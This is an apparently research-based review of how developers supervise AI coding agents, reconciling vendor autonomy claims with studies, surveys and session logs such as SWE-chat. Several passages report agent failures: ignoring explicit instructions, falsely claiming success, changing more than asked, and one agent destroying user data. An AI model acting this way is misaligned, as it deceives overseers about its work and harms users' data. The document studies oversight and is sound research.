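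| Park and colleagues | Published September 2026 | 19 experienced developers, including 4 graduate students | About 40 minutes of work on a video call, then a diagram of how they supervise |
| Wu and colleagues | August to September 2026 | 203 users of coding agents, mostly industry developers, interns and freelancers | Survey |

The developers in both observation studies brought their own tasks and talked through what they were doing. In the earlier study, five worked on production software for their jobs, three on exploratory work tasks and five on side projects. Huang and colleagues report close supervision even though they say their participants probably like AI more than most developers do. The researchers accepted this bias because they wanted to learn from people who were having some success with agents.

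At least one of these studies comes from inside the industry. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu work at Microsoft, which sells a coding agent, and they too describe a lot of human oversight.

### Planning before the agent starts

Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers. Eleven of them were building something new, and all 11 kept control of the design. Nine worked out the plan themselves. The other two had the agent draft a plan and then revised it.

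Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One engineering manager keeps a list of things the agent must never delete. Joint planning means working out the solution with the agent. When one engineer can't steer the agent to the right plan, they write the central few lines of code and let the agent build on them. At the web shop, forbidding changes to the tax module would be control in advance, and agreeing with the agent to keep the existing date library would be joint planning.

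Developers put very different amounts of effort into configuring their agents. One interviewee called the agent's instruction file the most important asset in a project and kept improving it, while another used the default settings.

Park and colleagues started from Thomas Sheridan's older framework for people who supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. Its five stages are Plan, Teach, Monitor, Intervene and Learn. A pilot plans a route and then has to teach it to the autopilot by translating it into commands. Developers often skipped that translation because an agent can work directly from a plan in ordinary language. One participant said "the planning itself was the teaching."

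The new framework has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Teach now covers only corrections that a developer sends after seeing the agent's work. Plan has its own loop because developers often revised a plan several times before letting the agent start.

### How many steps developers hand over at once

Huang and colleagues also measured how much work developers gave the agent at a time. They transcribed the prompts and plans from the recordings, and one of them counted the separate things the agent was asked to do in each. These could be items on a to-do list, verbs in a long sentence, or questions, depending on how the developer had written the request.

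The same researcher then counted the steps the agent actually carried out after each prompt. Suppose the web shop's developer types "fix the invoice test, rename the date function and update the documentation", then presses Escape after the renaming. The developer asked for three steps, and the agent executed two. If the developer types "do phase two of the plan" and phase two has five items, the agent may execute five steps for what looks like a single request.

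For each of the 13 participants, the researchers calculated the average number of steps the agent executed per prompt. The median of those averages was 1.8, so a typical participant had the agent do about two things before looking at the result or sending the next message. Two participants had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but they never had the agent execute more than six at a time. The two largest batches in the study were 13 and 12 steps, from different participants.

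The average number of steps an agent takes per prompt can hide the fact that a developer sometimes hands it a large task. If nine prompts lead to one step each and a tenth leads to 12, the average is 2.1, but more than half of the steps came from a single prompt.

Steps also vary in size. "Rename this variable" and "replace the date library" are each one step, but the second might take an agent all night and change 18,000 lines. The figure of 1.8 steps per prompt is compatible with Anthropic's usage logs, in which an average prompt led to about ten actions, because a single step can take ten tool calls. Steps per prompt measures how finely developers divide their instructions, so the figure is good evidence that these 13 people worked in small increments, but it can't be converted into minutes of unattended work.

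### Watching the agent, or waiting for it

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and that most never made a point of looking at its reasoning. When they did look, they usually just glanced. An unusually long run was one sign that made them suspect a problem. One engineer found that redirecting an agent that was going wrong didn't work, and would instead stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

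Participants mostly gave agents small tasks when working on production software, so researchers often had little to watch. One participant said these tasks took a "few dozen seconds to a minute". A few described runs of 15 to 25 minutes, but they were either working on prototypes or especially advanced users.

The observed developers supervised their agents more actively than interviewed developers reported doing, but the setting may have encouraged this. Someone who is sharing a screen with a researcher and talking through the work is unlikely to turn to something else while the agent runs. Interviewed developers may forget how often they glance at an agent during an ordinary day. The usual amount of live monitoring probably lies somewhere between what researchers observed and what developers reported.

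Park and colleagues found that some of the developers they studied turned to something else while the agent worked. These participants separated such periods from monitoring in the diagrams they drew, so the researchers made Wait its own stage. One participant planned and started another piece of work, while another did other work or watched YouTube. A third would read the agent's output for a while, leave, come back, and stop the agent if something looked badly wrong.

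The researchers showed participants Sheridan's five stages before the participants drew their diagrams, which could have influenced what they drew. But Sheridan's framework has no waiting stage, so participants are unlikely to have copied the waiting stage in their diagrams from it. Waiting is also the part of supervised work most like an unattended run.

In the largest of these surveys, by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to intervene mainly to keep the agent on the task they had in mind.

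These are percentages of people, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's log data on the share of turns that users interrupt. Someone who steps in once a week could give the same answer as someone who steps in every ten minutes.

### Reading the finished work

Nine of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed carefully reviewed every change. Three others, all working outside their usual field, gave the agent their requirements and let it work out the implementation. They watched its decisions and outputs but didn't necessarily read the code. The remaining developer fit neither description.

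The study's title says that professionals "don't vibe". Vibe coding originally meant trusting the AI and no longer reading the diffs. Three of the 13 professionals may not have read the code. If they didn't, the title is true only if control includes watching what the agent decides and what the program does. That definition seems reasonable, since all three set the requirements and paid attention to the results. But it is a looser kind of control than the title suggests, and the paper's conclusion acknowledges that developers don't always read the agent's code.

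On their latest task with an agent, 67 of the 99 survey respondents felt they had to change its code at least half the time, and only four said they never had to. They may have asked the agent to make these changes rather than typing them themselves.

In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, participants discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. One engineer reads and approves every line of serious software because colleagues rely on that engineer to know exactly how it works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design doesn't matter. Even a few corrections can make review slow, because participants felt they had to reread all of the code after each one in case the agent had changed something else.

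Many developers took shortcuts when checking the agent's work. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had been followed, and others skimmed the summary or the list of changed functions. One engineer had shipped a feature in the programming language Go, which they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them.

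Two developers can both truthfully say they reviewed everything, even if only one of them could have spotted a subtle mistake. The two studies also suggest that developers may check least closely where they are least able to notice an error, though both samples are small. The three observed developers who relied least on reading code were working on unfamiliar tasks, and interviewees said they trusted the agent more when they didn't know a technology well.

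Respondents to the 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues also reported incomplete review. About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code. The samples and questions differ too much between studies to show that developers became less strict between 2025 and 2026, and the nine people a researcher watched may well have reviewed more carefully than usual.

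### Passing the checks to other agents and to files

Developers can also have software do some of the supervising. Park and colleagues saw this mainly in online discussions. They analysed 102 Reddit threads, with almost 13,000 comments, from May to August 2026.

Some of these developers have one agent check another's work. In one setup, one agent writes the code and another points out faults, and they repeat this until the second finds no more. One developer has models from several companies audit each other because each misses different problems. Another runs separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, after finding that a single review of everything tends to produce generic advice. One developer still reads changes, but only after agents have removed the obvious mistakes. Another built a relay between Claude and Codex that freezes and sends an alert if anything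 odd happens.

Developers also turn corrections they keep repeating into permanent lines in the agent's instruction file or into hooks, which are small scripts that the coding tool runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. An agent may overlook a written instruction in a long conversation, but a hook runs every time. One developer's hook runs the most relevant test after each edit, so the agent gets immediate feedback if it has broken something. Another got tired of writing the same review comments and built a program that checks for those problems before each commit.

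Suppose the web shop's developer has told the agent four times to check invoices dated January 31, and then writes a hook that prints such an invoice after every change to the date code. The check might run hundreds of times without a human message, so one act of steering keeps directing the agent for as long as the project uses the hook. A researcher who arrives a month later will rarely see the developer mention January 31, and may conclude that the developer supervises less than before.

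One Reddit user reported that good plans let agents run "for days without interruption" and return clean code. Nobody verified this, but nothing else in the four studies comes as close to the long runs that vendors announce.

The threads can't show how common these arrangements are. Park and colleagues began with 41,757 posts, used a language model to find passages about supervision, and kept the threads with the most such passages, so the sample consists of threads that discuss supervision at length. Only six of the 102 threads came from a forum limited to developers with at least three years of experience.

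The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that using agents to review other agents' work was still uncommon in late summer 2026. Only 12% of respondents said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code, while 38% relied on automated tests, 56% inspected the diff, and 63% compared the output with the requirements.

### How much autonomy developers say they grant

None of the 99 respondents to the survey by Huang and colleagues described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work. One, who used agents for everything, wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering."

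The researchers took this result from free-text answers about what agents did well or badly and which tasks people preferred to do with or without them. They didn't ask directly whether an agent could work alone, so someone who occasionally left an agent running overnight might not have mentioned it. The evidence is stronger on the narrower question of whether agents are suitable for producing code in one go that needs no changes or checks. Twenty-three respondents described them as unsuitable for this, and only five described them as suitable. Yet 20 preferred to use agents for all or almost all of their tasks, so using agents widely doesn't necessarily mean leaving them unsupervised.

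Wu and colleagues asked about autonomy more directly, having respondents rate 11 development activities from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work by the agent). The share who chose 4 or 5, counted here as high autonomy, was 53% for testing, 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. This order fits the observations, in which developers kept control of the plan and let the agent carry it out.

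But people disagreed a lot about every activity. Even for testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. To find out where the differences came from, the researchers fitted a model that, in simplified form, splits each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer's tendency + activity's tendency + remainder

The developer's tendency is how much more or less autonomy a person grants than other developers do, across all activities. The activity's tendency is how much more or less autonomy developers in general grant for that activity than for other activities. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings came from each part.

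| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between developers | 27.6% |
| Differences between activities | 2.1% |
| Neither | 70.3% |

Differences in autonomy between developers were about 13 times as large as differences between activities. Who is using the agent is therefore a much better predictor of how much autonomy it gets than whether it is writing tests or documentation.

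The largest share of the variation is not explained by either the developer or the activity, but it may include a lot of sensible behaviour. Suppose one developer gives the agent a 5 for testing and a 2 for planning, and another does the opposite. Both developers and both activities average 3.5, so the model would put all of the variation in the remainder, even though each developer clearly treats the two activities differently. The remainder also includes measurement error. Some of the 27.6% may reflect how people fill in surveys, because two people with the same view can give different scores.

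Even so, in studies with only 13 or 19 participants, a few unusually cautious or relaxed developers can change the findings considerably.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent can do harm that never appears in a diff. It might read a file of passwords, send customer data to an outside service or delete a database, and still produce good code. Wu and colleagues therefore asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without looking closely.

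Among the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% did, and the difference could be due to chance. Whether someone reads the code carefully is therefore a poor predictor of whether they read the permission prompts carefully.

The 61% sounds somewhat worse than it is, because it includes anyone who often skipped a close look for at least one of seven types of action. Among all respondents, the share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If the share were only 21% for every type, and people's answers about the different types were unrelated, about 81% of respondents would often skip a close look for at least one. The actual figure for the whole sample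 was 64%. The habit is therefore concentrated in some people, who often skip a close look for several types of action, while about a third of respondents don't often do it for any.

The researchers treat quick approval as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

Developers who granted more autonomy didn't seem to compensate with other precautions. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and type of action, people who gave the agent more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did. People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review.

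The timing of the survey makes these answers harder to interpret. It ran in August and September 2026, and 79% of respondents used Claude Code, which made auto mode the default on several plans in mid-August. A respondent in auto mode would see few approval prompts. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask whether people had approved some actions in advance through their settings. Some "approvals without close review" may therefore have come from a setting rather than the user. The result still agrees with Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

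The word "control" in the 2025 study therefore needs some qualification. Developers can steer the design and code closely while paying much less attention to what the agent does on their machine.

### What fits into 45 minutes

Observation studies record what a researcher can see developers do in a short session, while interviews and surveys record the habits developers remember and choose to report. Neither method works well for studying long agent runs.

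An observer can't see all of a run that lasts longer than the observation. Suppose the web shop's developer spends from five to six in the evening planning how to replace the date library, starts the agent, goes home, and reads the result at nine the next morning. A researcher who watches from 5:15 to 6:00 sees careful planning, and one who watches from 9:00 to 9:45 sees careful review. Both would correctly report that the developer was in full control while they watched, but they would miss the fifteen hours in which the agent worked alone.

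The choice of tasks made researchers even less likely to see long runs. Park and colleagues asked for a task with a clear goal that would take about 40 minutes. Huang and colleagues allowed larger tasks that participants wouldn't finish, but asked them to wrap up after about 45 minutes. A developer who has a 71-step plan and runs at most six steps at a time needs at least 12 prompts. In a 45-minute session, that leaves less than four minutes per prompt for the agent to work and the developer to check the result, so a researcher is unlikely to see the whole plan carried out.

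The researchers also observed developers for only a short time. Thirteen sessions of 45 minutes and 19 of 40 minutes add up to about 22 hours, less than the single run of more than 30 hours that Anthropic announced for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's logs of ordinary use from around the time the 2025 sessions ended, fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted more than 25 minutes. If each of the 13 participants had sent 20 prompts, the expected number of turns that long among the resulting 260 would have been about 0.25. The researchers would probably have seen none even if their participants had been typical and had behaved as they do when unobserved.

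Short sessions can also miss human work done before or after them. The developer may have spent weeks on the instruction file that the agent reads at the start, and a colleague may send the change back the next day. Park and colleagues tried to address this by asking participants to extend their diagrams to other tasks, but this makes the diagrams depend partly on memory.

The length of the sessions can't fully explain why researchers report shorter runs than vendors do. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced users, most of whom used agents every day. These users could have described runs of any length, but the long runs they described lasted 15 to 25 minutes. Anthropic had already announced a seven-hour run that May.

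## Public session records that show both authorship and correction

Some open-source developers publish their agent sessions alongside their code, which lets researchers measure authorship and correction in the same piece of work. Companies that report what share of their code AI wrote don't publish the sessions behind that figure, so outsiders can't see how much developers corrected the agent. Usage logs show messages and interruptions, but rarely how much of the agent's code the developer kept. Neither source is enough to tell whether developers who let the agent write everything also object less.

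*SWE-chat*, which a group at Stanford built and keeps extending, is the largest public set of session records that shows both authorship and correction. The first release, in April 2026, contained about 6,000 sessions. The current version has almost 18,000, from 589 users, with data up to September. Some later papers still quote the April figures, several of which have changed a good deal.

### How a line gets its author

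Suppose the web shop's code is public and its developer opts in by installing a free logging tool from a company called Entire. The tool saves the prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls. According to Danjou's *how entire works under the hood*, each time the developer submits a prompt, and before the agent starts, the tool also compares the project's files with their last saved state. Any difference is work the developer did between turns. If the developer repaired two lines of the invoice function in another window, the comparison would show the repair, which can easily be absent from an agent's own log.

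Scarlett (2026), writing for Entire, explains that these snapshots are temporary until the developer commits. The tool then writes a permanent record with the transcript, prompts and attribution, and links it to the commit. The AI-written share of a commit is the agent's surviving lines as a percentage of all committed lines.

That count applies at the time of the commit. Entire says in its documentation that it doesn't assign each line a permanent owner, because lines shift, split and merge as a project's history changes. Its command for looking up a line's origin labels the whole commit, so a line edited by hand in an AI commit still shows up as AI. The snapshots also work less well if the developer and the agent change the same file at the same time.

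The Stanford researchers then work out how much of the agent's code the developer kept. They replay all the agent's edits in order, mark each line as the agent's or as already there, and compare the result with the commit. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines, then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has produced 120 lines, and 100 are left when it stops. If 71 of those reach the commit, that is 59% of the lines the agent produced, or 71% of the lines left when it stopped. The main survival figure in *SWE-chat* is the share of all lines produced, so it falls when an agent rewrites its own code, even if the developer keeps everything that remains.

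A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for pushback by labelling each user message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or an ordinary next step, based on the message and the conversation before it. Interruptions are recorded in the log, so identifying them doesn't depend on the model's labels.

### Nearly all-AI code and frequent objections

| | April 2026 release | September 2026 data |
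|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Code repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code | 41% | 41% |
| Sessions in which the agent wrote none of it | 23% | 25% |
| Agent-produced lines that survived into commits | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Claude Code turns that users interrupted or pushed back on | 44% | About half |

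The researchers call sessions in the fourth row "vibe coding", but they measured only who wrote the code. A developer who reads every line and has the agent make each correction falls into the same group as one who reads none of it.

Users pushed back at similar rates regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote. A commit written almost entirely by AI can therefore come from a session in which the user kept objecting. The web shop developer, for example, rejected two attempts at the invoice repair without typing any code.

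The trend over time also suggests that people are letting AI write more of the code without supervising it less. The share of sessions in which AI wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, while the rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable. If people were also giving up supervision, pushback should have fallen. The comparison is a little rough because the number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases, and the newcomers may work differently.

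The pushback rate is also an average over turns, so long sessions count for more than short ones. If nine sessions have two messages each and no pushback, and a tenth has 32 messages, 25 of which push back, the overall rate is 50% even though nobody objected in nine of the ten sessions. The similar rates show that heavily corrected sessions make up a good part of the nearly all-AI work, but a randomly chosen session of this kind may well be a short one that nobody corrected.

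The median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, shorter than in Anthropic's own logs, and one in a thousand lasts more than 55 minutes. Requests to write or restructure code take 6.3 minutes on average, and requests to explain or test it take 3.5 minutes. A small number of long turns must pull these averages far above the median. The April paper reported that the longest turns were clearly getting longer and had passed 100 minutes. In data through September, their length rises and falls with no clear trend.

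Just under 15% of the turns that users interrupted stopped right after the agent tried to leave plan mode, when it had finished its plan and was about to start on the code. Attempts to leave plan mode make up only 0.1% of the agent's tool calls. This agrees with in-person observations, in which developers also paid most attention to the plan.

### Corrections, second thoughts and missing details

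Some of this pushback is ordinary refinement. The labelling model's instructions classify a request to change a button's colour as a normal next step, but a change of requirements mid-task as a correction. If the web shop's developer asks for the month as a number, looks at the invoice and writes "actually, spell it out", the message counts as pushback even though the agent did what it was told.

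The researchers grouped many of the prompts into 20 topics. The pushback rate was highest, at 74%, in two of them, one of which was work on user interfaces. The high rate there fits the refinement explanation rather well, because people often discover what they want from an interface by looking at a first attempt.

Users also leave a lot out of their first message. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, examined 718 opening requests from the April release. In 88% of them, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. Only about 5% gave the behaviour they expected from a bug fix or their reason for wanting a feature. In tests on standard coding problems, adding the expected behaviour to a bug report raised the agents' success rate by 8 percentage points. A developer may find it quicker to type one line and add more only when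 the agent guesses wrong, in which case some pushback supplies details that the first message left out.

Changes of mind probably explain much less. In the April release, another model classified whole sessions by how the user behaved. It labeled only 5% of the nearly all-AI sessions as ones where the user changed goals along the way, compared with 10% of the others. It labeled the users in 47% of the nearly all-AI sessions "expert nitpickers", who keep the same goal and correct how the agent carries it out. The model's labels matched those of human judges in only about 69% of test cases, so these shares are approximate.

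*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a team based at Meta, offers indirect evidence that pushback comes partly from agents' shortcomings and not only from users' second thoughts. The team rebuilt 109 recorded sessions, 48 of them from *SWE-chat*, so that new agents could attempt the same work. A language model played the user and objected when it predicted that the original user would have. The team counted corrections separately from new requirements, and stronger agents generally needed fewer corrections while finishing more of the work. The 109 sessions are under 1% of the 11,260 that the team started with, because most couldn't be rebuilt and checked on another machine.

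In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 sessions with two agents, one told to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to repeat them. Their score combined the share of goals the agent met with the number of messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions scored higher in 52 sessions and lower in 23. At least some of the users' original objections were therefore to things the agent could have done differently.

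Both results depend on how well a model can imitate a developer. In about half of the replays in *SWE-WhatIf*, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested. *SWE-WhatIf* also tested the simulator from *SWE-Together* and found that it mostly accepted whatever a new agent did when none of the simulator's prepared messages fitted. An agent could therefore appear to need less correction simply because it took an unexpected approach.

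### How far to trust the pushback rate

The labelling model is less reliable than the definition of pushback. Two researchers independently sorted 90 messages into pushback and everything else, and agreed on 94% of them, so people can apply the category fairly consistently. The model matched the agreed labels on only 79 of 100 messages. GPT-5.4 matched 83, but the researchers chose the cheaper model because each label requires reading the whole conversation up to that point.

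Suppose the model labels 45 of 100 messages as pushback and mislabels 21 of the 100. The true number of pushback messages would be 24 if every mistake were a false alarm and 66 if every mistake were a miss. If the model is equally likely to mislabel pushback and other messages, the true number is about 41, close to the reported 45. So the reported rate is probably roughly right, but a difference of a few points is not reliable.

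Labelling errors also make groups look more alike than they are. If the labeller is wrong 21% of the time on both kinds of message, a true gap of 10 points between nearly all-AI sessions and the rest would appear as about 6. The similar pushback rates are therefore stronger evidence against a large difference, such as half as many objections when the agent writes everything, than against a modest one.

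As in other logs, some messages recorded under the user's name come from tools. Others are language model output that users pasted in, which *RealSWE* also had to remove. If a developer pastes another model's criticism of the agent's code, the labeller may well label it as pushback. The developer is still steering the agent, but may have done little more than copy and paste.

The users are also unusual in that they work on public projects, chose to install a new logging tool, and agreed to let strangers read their sessions. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository, where people use agents to build the logging tool. The other topic with a 74% pushback rate, debugging the records that link sessions to commits, consists mostly of prompts from that repository. An insurer's developers, who have private code and stricter rules about what they may merge, could differ in either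 direction.

For that reason, the 41% shouldn't be treated as an estimate for the whole software industry, and it can't confirm or refute any company's percentage. The problem affects the link between authorship and correction less, because showing that link only requires a substantial number of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything and the user kept objecting. These records contain many. Early adopters might correct their agents more than other people do, but they probably also hand over the most work.

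Logging also misses some of the worst sessions, because when a developer throws away all of the agent's work, there is no commit to bring the session into the collection. These sessions presumably involve a lot of pushback or an early interruption. Their absence makes the agents look more successful than they are, and probably makes users look a little less critical.

### Whether surviving code is good code or unread code

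In the current data, 59.4% of the lines that agents produced survived into commits. The AI-written share of code leaves out the discarded lines because it counts only those that remain. The 59.4% figure covers just under half of the sessions, those the researchers could match unambiguously to a commit.

In the April release, developers left about 42% of the agents' code out of the commit, by far the largest loss, and overwrote less than a tenth of the agents' code themselves. Leaving code out can be a judgement on its quality, but agents also write test scripts and debugging lines that nobody meant to keep. Moved code could also look deleted, so the researchers closely examined 100 deletions. In 92 of them, the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form, so moved code doesn't distort the figure much.

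The rise from 44.3% to 59.4% between the releases is hard to interpret. Newer models may write more usable code, or developers may have become less choosy. The later data also cover many more projects and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions.

The same ambiguity affects the comparison between kinds of session. In April, 59% of the agents' lines survived when the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, and 38% survived when the person and the agent both wrote some. The researchers acknowledge that the higher rate could reflect either better output or less scrutiny. Part of the gap also comes from how sessions are grouped, because enough rewriting by hand moves a session out of the nearly all-AI group, whatever the quality of the code. For example, if the web shop's developer rewrites 10 of the agent's 100 lines by hand, survival falls to 90% and the session moves into the shared group.

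A security check gives some support to the idea that developers scrutinize AI-written code less. The researchers used a program to scan the code for known weaknesses before and after each commit. In the April release, commits written almost entirely by AI introduced 0.76 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about nine times the rate in commits that people wrote alone (0.08). They also fixed more, 0.52 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.04, so the net increase was about six times as large. In the current data, a third of the weaknesses are of one kind, a loose reference to outside code in the files that control automated builds. An agent that often edits such files would have a high rate even if the developer reviewed its work with average care.

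The steady pushback is some evidence that users don't accept whatever they get, but it doesn't show that they read the code. A developer who writes "it's still crashing" has run the program but may not have opened a single file. Developers who only run the program can miss weaknesses that don't stop it from working normally.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what the objections were about, which the rates don't show. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. 5,785 of the sessions come from the April release of *SWE-chat*, so the study isn't an independent confirmation of *SWE-chat*'s findings. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories, and most took place inside a code editor, where *SWE-chat* has little coverage. One of the researchers works at Google, which sells coding agents.

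The study defines misalignment as a breakdown between the developer and the agent that is visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every episode it found, with supporting quotations. It then reviewed the 29,896 records and removed almost half, either because the developer had never complained about the problem or because the agent may have done the supposedly missing work outside the visible chat. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

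| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 12% |
| It did more than the developer had asked | 10% |
| It used a malformed command or tool call | 3% |

An episode can belong to more than one row. In one episode, a developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format. In another, the developer asked for a full check of a finished task. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer immediately hit a database error.

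Faulty code accounted for fewer than one episode in five. Developers more often objected that the agent had ignored an instruction, misunderstood a request or claimed a success that hadn't happened. The researchers blamed an unclear instruction for 15% of episodes and a failure to follow a clear one for 36%. In another 27% they couldn't determine the cause.

False claims of success matter most when nobody is watching the agent. If an agent works overnight and reports in the morning that everything passes, its log looks the same whether or not the report is true. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but false claims of success and violations of instructions each made up a growing share of the episodes. The fall may partly reflect a change in the sample, because command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes per message, became more common.

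Tang and colleagues counted about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions. More than two thirds of those sessions come from the April release of *SWE-chat*, which reports pushback after 39% of turns. Different definitions explain much of this gap. One episode can include several objections, and the model was told to record only episodes that held the developer up and to leave out doubtful ones. A developer who says "no, the other file" and gets the right file ten seconds later has pushed back, but the exchange may not count as an episode. Most pushback is probably this minor, so it is good evidence of steering but weaker evidence of failure.

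The damage was usually small. In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only time or trust, and in another 8.4% the agent did harm that was easy to undo. In 11 episodes the harm was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent destroyed existing user data by changing a login system, then proposed changes that would have deleted the data again.

A resolution is visible in the conversation in only 9.3% of episodes (1,504). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. In the other 90.7% of episodes, it is unclear from the log whether anyone solved the problem, since people tend to report failures and then move on without confirming that a repair worked.

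The 3% figure almost certainly understates how often agents catch their own mistakes. The study includes an episode only if the developer objects, so it misses cases where an agent breaks a test and repairs it before anyone complains. The study also undercounts takeovers, because a developer who fixes the code by hand without saying so leaves no message to find. It also excludes mistakes the developer never noticed, including any that reached customers.

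## Why the two pictures differ

The public session records show that a developer can let an agent write nearly all of the code and still keep objecting to its work. The same session can support both a vendor's headline claim and a research finding that seems to contradict it.

### One invented session

The following session is invented and uses round numbers. A web shop's developer sends an agent ten prompts to replace the date library. Nine of the resulting turns last one minute each, and one lasts 40 minutes. The agent writes 1,000 lines. The developer commits 600 of them, along with five lines typed by hand. Automatic approval is on the whole time. The developer interrupts one turn and pushes back after four others.

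| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI-written share of the commit | 99% |
| Agent's lines that survived into the commit | 60% |
| Longest run | 40 minutes |
| Median turn | 1 minute |
| Average turn | 4.9 minutes |
| Turns with automatic approval on | 100% |
| Turns the developer interrupted or pushed back on | 50% |
| The long turn's share of all turns | 10% |
| The long turn's share of the agent's working time | 82% |

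A vendor could truthfully announce that its agent wrote 99% of a change and worked for 40 minutes without asking permission, while a researcher studying the same session could report that the developer contested every other turn and that 40% of the agent's lines never reached the commit. *SWE-chat* defines such a session as vibe coding because the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code. Huang and colleagues would probably have called it control because the developer kept checking and redirecting the agent.

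The 50% is a share of turns, and the share of working time could be much lower or higher. If the five contested turns each lasted one minute, they make up 5 of the agent's 49 working minutes, or 10%, but if they include the long turn, they make up 44 minutes, or 90%.

### What explains most of the gap

Some explanations for the gap clearly matter more than others, but nobody can calculate the exact share each one accounts for, because lines, minutes and messages have no common unit.

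Most of the apparent contradiction arises because vendors and researchers measure different things. Vendors' headlines are mainly about how much code agents write and how long they work, while researchers who watch developers mainly study how people steer agents. When the two groups measure the same thing, they roughly agree. Anthropic found that Claude Code users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience. *SWE-chat* reports 3.5% to 5.2%, counting only Claude Code in this comparison to match Anthropic's study. Anthropic's rates are higher than the independent researchers' rates, the opposite of what one would expect if vendors were hiding how much people steer.

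Reported run lengths differ mainly because some figures describe the best case and others the typical case. A 30-hour run is 2,400 times as long as Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds. The same choice affects figures for daily agent use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, a public summary of its Codex research, reports that the heaviest 1% of users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread across parallel agents. The full paper also reports the median employee's figure of 2.5 hours, which is less than a twentieth of that.

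Counting output instead of people can change a figure as much as picking a record can. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in organisations that use OpenAI's products. Only 17.3% of the people active on either product had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but Codex produced 63.3% of the output. Among people with personal accounts, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output. Agents would therefore look like a minority habit in a report that counts people, but like a large part of AI use, or even most of it, in one that counts output.

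These three explanations probably account for most of the gap between the headlines. None of them depends on developers behaving differently, since the invented session illustrates all three with one developer.

### Different people and different dates

Some of the gap is a real difference in how people work. Johnston and colleagues applied the same measures to three groups of Codex users in the same week of June 2026:

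| During the week | OpenAI staff | Users in other organisations | Users with personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran at least two agents at once | 89% | 33% | 36% |
| Used at least one skill | 96% | 30% | 26% |

The product and the definitions are the same, so counting different things can't explain differences this large. The researchers point out that OpenAI's staff know the models well, can use them without limits, and learn techniques from colleagues. A vendor's account of its own engineers is therefore a poor guide to how developers at an insurer work now, though it may give some idea of how they will work later.

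Differences between groups don't explain why vendors seem to describe autonomy while researchers seem to describe control. Anthropic's own staff, who ought to be among the most trusting users, still intervened about three times per session in December 2025.

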